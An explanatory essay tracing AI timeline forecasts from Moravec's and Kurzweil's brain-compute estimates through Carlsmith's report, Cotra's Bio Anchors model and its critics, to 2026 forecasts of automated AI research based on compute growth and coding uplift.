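Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast human-level AI without assuming any particular kind of chip. He had already been disappointed by exotic hardware. During a sabbatical in 1992, he tried to run a robot-mapping program on the Connection Machine CM-2, a grid of 4,096 small processors. Data moved between the processors so slowly that he never got more than about 40 million instructions per second (MIPS), compared with 20 MIPS on his ordinary desktop workstation. Moravec described the experience in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), while answering questions from the economist Robin Hanson, and concluded that two workstations would have been better and cheaper.

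Moravec estimated how many instructions per second a computer would need to do the brain's job, then used price trends to predict when that much computing would be affordable. He believed slow computers had held AI back. By his account, AI researchers were stuck at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) from 1960 to 1990 because they bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. A vision program could follow a white line at 1 MIPS and a road at 100 MIPS. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, disagreed. According to Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

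### From the retina to 100 million MIPS

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because he knew how to program something similar. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so:

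1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

He put the brain's volume at about 100,000 times the retina's:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

This is 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or about 1,000 for each neuron. Moravec didn't think that was enough to simulate individual neurons. He assumed that efficient programs could do the work of groups of about a thousand neurons without simulating each one.

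Moravec checked the result against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position. At chess, then, Deep Blue matched an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a third or a three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

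The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected in the same exchange that the retina is flat and highly specialised, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. His own rough estimate assumed about 10¹⁴ links between groups of cortical neurons, each carrying 100 spikes a second, and one instruction per spike. This came to 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that the retina might do more computing for its size than other tissue, in which case his own estimate was too high.

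### From MIPS to a date

Supercomputers in 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, but Moravec doubted that anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to do what a person could do. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. If computing power at a given price doubles every *T* years, the wait is:

years = *T* × log₂(power needed / power available)

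AI programs in 1998 typically ran on about 500 MIPS, so reaching 100 million MIPS required 200,000 times more computing power, or 17.6 doublings. At the late 1990s rate of one doubling a year, that would take until 2016. It would take until 2024 with a doubling every 18 months, and until 2033 with one every two years. Researchers' machines often cost more than $1,000, which adds a few years to these dates for a $1,000 machine. Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

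He had made similar forecasts before:

| Forecast | How he scaled up | Operations a second | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Counted switching operations in the brain | 1 trillion | About ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| *Mind Children* (1988) | Retina, by number of neurons | 10 trillion | $10 million supercomputer before 2010, $1,000 computer by 2030 |
| 1998 | Retina, by volume | 100 trillion | $1,000 computer in the 2020s |

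In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec equated his 1988 estimate of the brain's computing power with ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. His estimate rose tenfold between 1988 and 1998, but his predicted date for human equivalence hardly moved because the price of computing had fallen faster than he expected. He had been much too optimistic in an earlier essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, which suggested that a suitable system might achieve human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade", meaning the 1980s.

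These dates are less certain than the formula makes them look. A tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power shifts the date by only 3.3 doublings, but a slower trend lengthens every doubling. The formula also assumes that software will be ready when the hardware is. Hanson pointed out that Moravec's examples, such as chess and vision, came from fields that obviously needed fast computers, while researchers in other fields thought their programs lacked knowledge instead. Moravec answered that "computer power is the pacing factor for AI". Both had a point, and training later connected computing power with knowledge, because a language model acquires its knowledge by using computation to learn from text.

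### Kurzweil's number and his route

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the same kind of forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), but drew on more parts of the brain. Moravec's estimate from the retina implied 10¹⁴ calculations a second for the whole brain. A program that located sounds needed 10¹¹, and the brain regions that locate sounds hold at least 0.1% of its neurons, which again implied about 10¹⁴. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum used 10⁸, or 10,000 per neuron, which comes to 10¹⁵ for the brain's 10¹¹ neurons. Kurzweil chose 10¹⁶ to be safe.

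According to The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), he predicted that $1,000 would buy this much computing by around 2020. His price charts pointed to 2025 for personal computers, but he brought the date forward partly because specialised chips, like those already used for video game graphics, could do repetitive calculations far more cheaply. He was right that such chips would be important, though he expected them to simulate the brain.

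Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient", according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He wanted to develop the software by reverse-engineering the brain, working out what each region does and writing programs that do the same. Brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, so he thought that researchers would have effective models of most of the brain by about 2025 and that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

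The Human Brain Project's results show that the reverse-engineering forecast failed. Language models learned from text instead, which didn't require a model of the brain. The deadline for the Turing test is still three years away, so the prediction about what AI would achieve could come true even though the predicted method was wrong.

### Carlsmith's four methods

The most thorough estimate came from Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who was working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), describes four methods:

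| Method | Reasoning | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Add up the arithmetic needed to model signals and learning | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional | Scale up a program that imitates one part of the brain | 10¹² to 10²⁰ |
| Limit | Use the brain's energy supply to set a ceiling | About 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | Compare how fast brains and computers move information | 10¹⁴ or less, or 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

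He trusted the mechanistic method most. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he estimated that each neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second, well below the ten pulses Mead assumed. So synapses receive 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second in total. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each spike gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Computing when each neuron fires takes a similar amount, and he thought learning would probably fit in the same range. Chemical signals and other slower processes matter to the brain, but he guessed they would add little to the total.

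Moravec's calculation is an example of the functional method. Carlsmith objected that the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It can also anticipate motion, for example, and signal when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina, though they may use more computation than necessary.

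Carlsmith also based an estimate on an image-recognition network, which needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to classify ten images a second. If matching human vision on this task takes 100 times as much, and people use 0.1% of the brain's capacity for it, the whole brain comes to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If they use 0.01%, it comes to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith called the inputs to this calculation "very made-up".

The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. At that minimum, a computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. The brain may not work by anything like FLOPs, so this isn't a strict limit on the brain.

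Overall, he thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. These are estimates of how much computing power would be enough, so a better design than the brain's could need less. He also warned that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low figures.

### Did the hardware arrive on time?

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* gives its peak speed as 104.8 trillion 32-bit operations a second. If one operation counts as one instruction, a home computer with this card could reach Moravec's 100 million MIPS five years before his deadline.

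The chips that companies buy for AI cost far more. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that Nvidia's GB300 costs $38,000 to $49,000, and Wccftech lists its speeds. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* that Morgan Stanley estimates the newer Rubin at about $55,000 in 2026, with memory priced separately.

| Chip and type of operation | Trillion operations a second per $1,000 |
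|---|---|
| RTX 5090, 32-bit | 52 |
| GB300, 8-bit | 102 to 132 |
| GB300, 4-bit | 306 to 395 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 640 |
| RTX 5090, Nvidia's "AI TOPS" | 1,680 |
| *Moravec's target* | *100* |
| *Kurzweil's target* | *10,000* |

Moravec's hardware date held up well. At 32-bit precision, $1,000 still bought only half his target, but most AI no longer needs that much precision. The comparison overstates the chips' performance in one way, because he measured MIPS with benchmark programs that also tested memory, while the chip figures are peak speeds reached only on suitable work.

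But the RTX 5090 has about 3,000 times less memory than Moravec expected a humanlike machine to need. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, which comes to 100 terabytes, and the card has 32 gigabytes.

Hardware did not reach Kurzweil's target of 10¹⁶ operations per second for $1,000 by the date he gave. Even by the rating on NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page, which counts low-precision AI operations, $1,000 bought only a sixth of that in 2025. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, whereas Moravec saw it double every year in the late 1990s. At the rate Epoch AI found, Rubin's successors would need about seven more years to reach Kurzweil's target. In Scientific American, Kurzweil also expected the average personal computer to equal 1,000 brains by 2029. By his 2005 figure for one brain, that would take about 3,000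 times the RTX 5090's highest rating.

Carlsmith's central estimate, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, is easier to reach if price doesn't matter. In 2020 he compared it with Nvidia's V100, which did up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost around $10,000. One Rubin GPU does about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, four times his estimate. Reaching the top of his main range, 10¹⁷, would take 25 Rubin GPUs, or about $1.4 million excluding memory.

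### Running a mind and training one

All of these figures describe the computing needed to run an intelligent program, but producing the program can take far more. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as much, to train. A machine just fast enough to classify one picture a second would need a billion seconds, or 32 years, to train the network. Training it in three months would take about 127 such machines. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his estimates to forecast training costs, an approach that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected entirely.

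Moravec had noticed the difference, and expected factories to train robots' software on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own, then copy the results into every machine. Companies develop AI in roughly this way now, but he greatly underestimated the scale. The data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs that Nvidia describes could do about 1.6 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations a second, more than a million times his figure for a brain. At Morgan Stanley's estimate of $7.8 million for a rack of 72 GPUs, its racks would cost about $4.3 billion.

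The ability to copy software also weakens his reason for waiting until a brain's worth of computing cost $1,000. A twenty-million-dollar computer is too expensive to replace one worker, but it can be well worth the price if it trains a program that millions of people use. Developers therefore had a reason to buy very large computers long before home machines reached his threshold.

Several computers have passed Moravec's figure, with very different results. IBM's Blue Gene/L was doing 100 trillion calculations a second in August 2005, seven years before AlexNet. A single processor, the V100, reached the same speed in 2017. In 2020, image networks could sort photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people, but they could still misclassify slightly altered pictures.

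By 2025 a home computer at the threshold could do much more. At 16 bits per weight, Qwen3-4B takes up about 8 gigabytes, so it fits easily in the memory of an RTX 5090. Its reasoning version can solve about three-quarters of the problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. But it works only with text, while Moravec had in mind robots that could also see, move and use their hands.

These machines had similar peak speeds and differed mostly in their software, which developers had produced with far larger computers. Moravec had not foreseen which software would work. In 1998, more specialised methods seemed to him much better than neural networks for controlling robots. That mistake would have harmed a forecast based on a particular design, but his date depended only on the amount of computing and its price.

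## The Bio Anchors forecast of 2020

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020), a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated that a single project could afford enough computation to train a transformative AI (TAI) around 2050. A transformative AI is one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra based her date on the computation needed to train a mind, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had based theirs on the computing power needed to run one.

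In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander revisited Cotra's report, usually known as Bio Anchors, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. He wrote that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible, since most estimates now fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s, but he thought most of her assumptions had held up well. Her forecast combined a biology-based claim about how much computation was needed with several claims about technology and spending, so we can check each claim separately.

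### Six biological anchors

Cotra started from Carlsmith's central estimate that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would match the brain. No single rule converts this into the computation needed for training, so she tried six, which she called anchors. Her preferred three treat the future AI as a scaled-up version of the neural networks of 2020:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *N*

*F* is the computation the model does per second of experience, where a second of experience is as much data as a person takes in each second. Cotra set *F* at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times the figure for the brain. *N* is the number of training examples, which rises with the size of the network. A typical network with that value of *F* would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. *H*, the horizon, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.

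A model that predicts the next word gets feedback on every word, but a model learning to run a company might wait years for results. With examples that last about 32 seconds, Cotra's median estimate was 10³¹ FLOP, which implies about 30 trillion examples:

10¹⁶ × 32 × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 10³¹

With examples about a year long, it was 10³⁸. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. For example, in one of her calculations, some fraction of the training goes to skills with one-second feedback, the same fraction of what remains goes to skills with ten-second feedback, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that fraction is 80%, but 4.4 years if it is 20%.

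The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, this comes to 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra thought this was far too low, because GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, had processed about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading and AlphaStar had gone through 10,000 lifetimes of experience. She therefore multiplied the figure by 1,000. She also gave little or no probability to amounts that companies could already afford, because if one of those amounts were enough, someone would probably have built a transformative AI already. This raised the median to 10²⁸.

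The evolution anchor counts the computation of every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. If each did 10,000 FLOP/s, then over 10¹⁶ seconds they did:

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The genome anchor assumes that the AI has only as many weights as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, but that each training example lasts for years. Cotra was sceptical of this anchor. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a person's, so by similar reasoning a mouse-like model that could quickly learn new games would have cost only about $2 million to train, yet nobody had managed to train one.

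| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation up to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many weights as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
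| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

These weights come from Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander's first review of the report. Epoch AI gives 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that training would take more computation than any anchor implies.

### Spending, prices and algorithms

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the medium-horizon anchor would have cost 300 quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected three trends to bring the price within reach:

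- **Spending.** The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. Spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.
- **Chips.** The price of a given amount of computation would halve every 2.5 years, levelling off after a millionfold improvement.
- **Algorithms.** Better methods would halve the computation needed for training every two to three years, up to a limit that varied between anchors.

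Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mostly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet's accuracy had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers can work directly on a simple benchmark, while nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative AI. She admitted that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model.

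According to Epoch AI, the combined model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The exact median was 2052, but Cotra rounded it to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

When Alexander changed the weights, prices, spending and rate of algorithmic progress in 2022, the median moved only to about 2065. This made the forecast seem robust, but his test couldn't show how much each assumption mattered because some of his changes moved the median in opposite directions. He made algorithms improve faster, but he also made chips improve more slowly and lowered the limit on spending.

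### The tenfold penalty

Cotra gave her future model ten times the brain's computation because she thought the algorithms of 2020 were less efficient than the brain. Part of her evidence came from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her. He had compared human technologies such as dialysis machines, solar panels and a GPU with their natural counterparts. The human designs typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make.

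The penalty has a larger effect than its size suggests, because a model that does ten times as much computation also tends to have more weights and so needs more training examples. Cotra calculated that a tenfold change in the model's computation changes the computation needed to train it about a hundredfold.

David Schneider-Joseph objected in 2026 that this adjustment would have been much the same in 2000 or 2040. The forecast subtracts progress made after 2020, so it requires a figure specific to that year, but comparing a dialysis machine with a kidney provides no information about the neural-network algorithms of a particular year.

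The predicted date keeps moving later if every new forecast starts from the same training requirement. Suppose someone had used the method in 2000 and estimated that training would take 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with that year's algorithms. If the requirement halved every 2.5 years, it would fall 256-fold by 2020, to about 10³². But Cotra used 3 × 10³⁴ for 2020. Someone repeating the exercise in 2040 might use 3 × 10³⁴ again, even though Cotra's model expected the requirement to have fallen to about 10³² by then.

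Not all of Cotra's evidence has this problem. She also compared existing AI systems with animals whose brains do a similar amount of computation, and that comparison does depend on how good the algorithms are at the time. Alexander gives the example of AlphaStar, which seemed to her about as impressive as a honeybee, though he wondered what the two were supposed to be equally impressive at. Her scaling trends also came from recent networks. But the penalty itself was a rough judgment, and the list of machines made it look better supported than it was.

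### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out his objections in a December 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which Alexander quotes at length. Yudkowsky argued that the amount of computation the brain uses is weak evidence of how much a different design would need. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy differently. He thought they would use computation differently too, and that not knowing how either one works was no reason to expect the amounts to match.

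He also doubted that algorithmic progress could be treated as a steady reduction in the computation a task requires. If the algorithms of 2006 were only a few times less efficient than those of 2016, a programmer with 2006 methods should have been able to play professional-level Go using 8 to 16 times as much computation as DeepMind's AlphaGo. He considered this absurd. New methods often make tasks possible that the old methods could not do at any realistic scale.

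Christiano offered some evidence from chess, where a program with modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer championship using about one-fiftieth of the winner's computation. But he conceded that the old algorithms could not be scaled up to modern performance. So the reduction in computation from the same progress looks enormous on a new task but modest on an old one, such as matching AlexNet, which Cotra had used as her measure.

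Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the forecast's purpose. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended it as a way to set rough limits. He argued that training one huge network is a brute-force method, and that if a company can afford it by a certain date, someone will probably have built transformative AI by then, using either that method or a cheaper one. The forecast therefore doesn't need AI to work like a brain.

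This argument works only if the brute-force method would succeed. Yudkowsky suspected it would not, and that scaling up the exact GPT design would stop helping much around the level one might expect from GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to the GPT design was a strong contender. Karnofsky has been closer to right so far, since larger Transformers kept improving, although new training methods also contributed to later progress.

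But calling the forecast an upper limit doesn't make its median accurate. A limit of 2050 is consistent with AI arriving in 2027, 2035 or 2049. Cotra saw reasons to expect AI both earlier and later than her model suggested, and treated the result as a central estimate. Yudkowsky was right that this estimate was probably too late, though he expected AI to arrive sooner because of a new approach. Alexander argues that the existing approach improved faster than Cotra had assumed.

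### Davidson's update

In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040. In 2023, her colleague Tom Davidson extended the model in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that can readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional.

Davidson combined hardware and software in a single measure, effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. In Open Philanthropy's example, one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. His model also included a feedback loop in which AI that can do some research speeds up progress in chips and algorithms, and that progress produces better AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expected it to take about three years to go from AI that could do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to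 AI that could do all of them.

Alexander reports that adding the feedback loop brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. But AI had barely begun to speed up its own development during the years he was scoring, so leaving out the loop can't explain why progress was already faster than forecast.

### What happened between 2020 and 2025

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements, and Alexander used the results to score both forecasts. The first two columns show each factor's yearly multiplier, and the last two show the total multiplier after five years at that rate.

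| Factor | Forecast, per year | Measured, per year | Forecast, five years | Measured, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 14 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Length of training runs | not included | 1.5 | 1 | 7.6 |
| Computation (the three above multiplied) | 1.8 | 3.6 | 20 | 580 |
| Algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 243 |
| Effective compute | 2.4 | 10.7 | 74 | 141,000 |

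Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year. This looks like a slip, because the forecast rates multiply to 2.4, and 3.6 is the measured growth in computation alone.

The comparison is also unfair to Cotra in one respect. The spending rate of 1.4 a year is her two-year doubling, which she meant to start in 2025. For the years before that, she expected a much faster rise, to a training run costing $1 billion. By her price forecast, each dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, so the largest run would use:

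10⁹ × (4 × 10¹⁷) = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Alexander puts GPT-3's training at about 10²³ FLOP. A 580-fold increase brings that to about 6 × 10²⁵, and estimates for GPT-4.5, released in 2025, exceed 10²⁶. So Cotra did not underestimate the size of training runs in 2025 and may have slightly overestimated it. The slower growth she forecast from 2025 onwards is more doubtful. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That figure covers the whole industry rather than the largest training run, but it is well above the 1.8-fold a year that Cotra's rates imply.

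The forecast was much further off on algorithms. Cotra expected them to become about four times as efficient in five years, and they became about 243 times as efficient. She had adjusted the Hernandez and Brown figure in the wrong direction, but even their unadjusted rate of about 1.7-fold a year would have given only a 13-fold gain. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress can vary tenfold depending on the difficulty of the task. By 2020 researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for matching AlexNet, while the most advanced AI systems still had plenty of room to improve.

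The medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight, shows how much each error matters. Moravec's formula for the wait works here too, with effective compute in place of instructions per second. Under Cotra's assumptions, effective compute in 2025 is 4 × 10²⁶ multiplied by 3.7, or about 1.5 × 10²⁷. Reaching 3 × 10³⁴ requires a 20-millionfold increase, which takes just under 20 years if effective compute grows 2.4 times a year.

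| Growth figures used | Year the anchor is reached |
|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2045 |
| Cotra's, with measured computation | 2037 |
| Cotra's, with measured algorithmic progress | 2032 |
| Both measured | 2031 |

These dates leave out Cotra's limits on growth and the other anchors, which pushed her overall median later. But they support Alexander's conclusion that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. Cotra made that error in extrapolating a trend, and she would have made it even if she had taken her target from somewhere other than biology.

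Two earlier critics had nearly found the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that a complicated-looking model could depend on just one or two numbers, and that the figure for algorithms rested on a single paper about image recognition. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, and criticised her for using fixed values for chip prices and algorithmic progress. Using ranges would have spread her dates more widely and raised her probability of very early AI. Her published forecast gave less than a 10% chance that AI would arrive by the date Alexander now considers a reasonable median.

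### How much of the error came from biology

Alexander says that putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model moves the date to 2030, but Crox made two changes to get that result. The first, using faster growth rates, moved the model's date for automating the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. The second cut the requirement from 10³⁶ effective FLOP, which lies between Cotra's medium and long anchors, to about 2 × 10³², and on its own moved the date to 2032. Together, the changes moved it to late 2028, and averaging over a range of assumptions gave 2030.

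Crox lowered the requirement because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks. That percentage is hard to measure, so his new figure could easily be wrong too. But if he is right, the old requirement, which was supposed to be based on biology, was about 5,000 times too high, and the growth rates were not the forecast's only serious error.

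One critic who replied to Alexander thought he had been too lenient with the method. A rough estimate can be quite accurate when each input is off by a factor of two, because some errors cancel out. But it fails if an input is unrelated to the quantity it is supposed to measure. The critic considered the nematodes an obvious example, since the number of worms alive in the distant past has no clear connection to how an engineer should train a network. Alexander had defended the anchors by noting that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one barely changes the result. The critic replied that when a method produces such strange estimates, we should also distrust the ones that look reasonable.

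That is a strong objection to averaging the anchors, but it explains the missed date less well. The medium-horizon anchor does not involve worms, and it gives 2031 with the measured growth rates. That date could still be luck, since nobody knows whether 3 × 10³⁴ is the right requirement.

The critic also argued that Alexander had missed a change of the kind Yudkowsky predicted. From 2024, companies improved their models by letting them compute for longer before answering. OpenAI's GPT-5 used only about two and a half times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had increased it about a hundredfold. Cotra's model didn't include computation spent on answering. Alexander accepts that the shift changed the trend but doesn't think it was large enough to count as a new paradigm. Others replied that computing for longer soon becomes expensive, so this method can't replace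 growth in training computation for long.

The anchors have hardly been tested yet. By the measured rates, effective compute reached about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2025, just past the median of the lifetime anchor. AI had not transformed the world by then as the Industrial Revolution did. This is mild evidence against the lifetime anchor, but Cotra had given it a weight of only 5%.

Alexander thinks the evidence has also ruled out a horizon of seconds. He cites measurements by the evaluation group METR showing that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. But METR measures how long a task a trained model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how long a model must wait for feedback during training. If a model learns mainly by predicting the next word and can then do hours of work, short training examples may be enough. The short-horizon anchor also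 requires 10³¹ FLOP, about 700 times the effective compute of 2025. At the measured rate of growth, developers would reach that level in late 2027.

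## How much hardware should count in an AI timeline made now

Forecasters in late 2026 still care a great deal about computation. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls scaling it up "the key to AI progress". But the newest forecasts start from what AI systems can already do and use the growth of computation to estimate how quickly those abilities will improve, rather than basing a date on when computers will match the brain.

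### The AI Futures Model

One of the most detailed current forecasts is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which a small nonprofit group revises every few months. It predicts when AI will pass a series of milestones:

- **Automated Coder.** The leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** The company would sooner rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
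- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI.** AI does better than top human experts at virtually every task.

Hardware enters the model through effective compute, Davidson's combined measure of hardware and software. The AI Futures Project assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of points to AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. In August 2026 the group put the leading score at 161, rising by 15 points a year. The model also includes a feedback loop like Davidson's, in which AI speeds up AI research. Chips limit this loop, because researchers need them to run experiments and to train each improved model. The group leaves out the possibility that AI will also speed up chip design and production.

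Better judgment about which experiments to run can partly make up for a shortage of chips. *TasteVal* (2026) measured this skill in AI systems and expressed it as a multiplier on computation. A researcher with a multiplier of 3 gets as much progress from one chip as an ordinary researcher gets from three. The forecast is very sensitive to how fast this skill improves after AI has taken over coding.

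The group also has to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The first version of this estimate relied on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised this method because changing one assumption about the trend could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

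The simplest version assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate:

months = *D* × log₂((*U*target − 1) / (*U*now − 1))

Here *D* is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Other inputs give quite different dates:

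| Present uplift | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | April 2030 |

In an April survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4, though they may overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible uplift. None of these calculations includes the speed or price of a chip, but the full model does adjust the trend if computation starts growing faster or slower.

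In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given that less than a 4% chance. Assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much, all the forecasters in the group now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

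| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Full model, using only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The February date looks the least reliable. The group had considered a 1.7-fold speed-up so unlikely that only a small share of its simulations matched it, and those had unusual settings. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later.

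Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely confirmed METR's findings but thinks people are reading too much into them. The findings concern AI research, and an AI that excels at it might still lack the data to master other fields. He also thinks more computation for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration. If he is right, part of Anthropic's speed-up came from buying chips, and that part won't grow just because its AI gets better.

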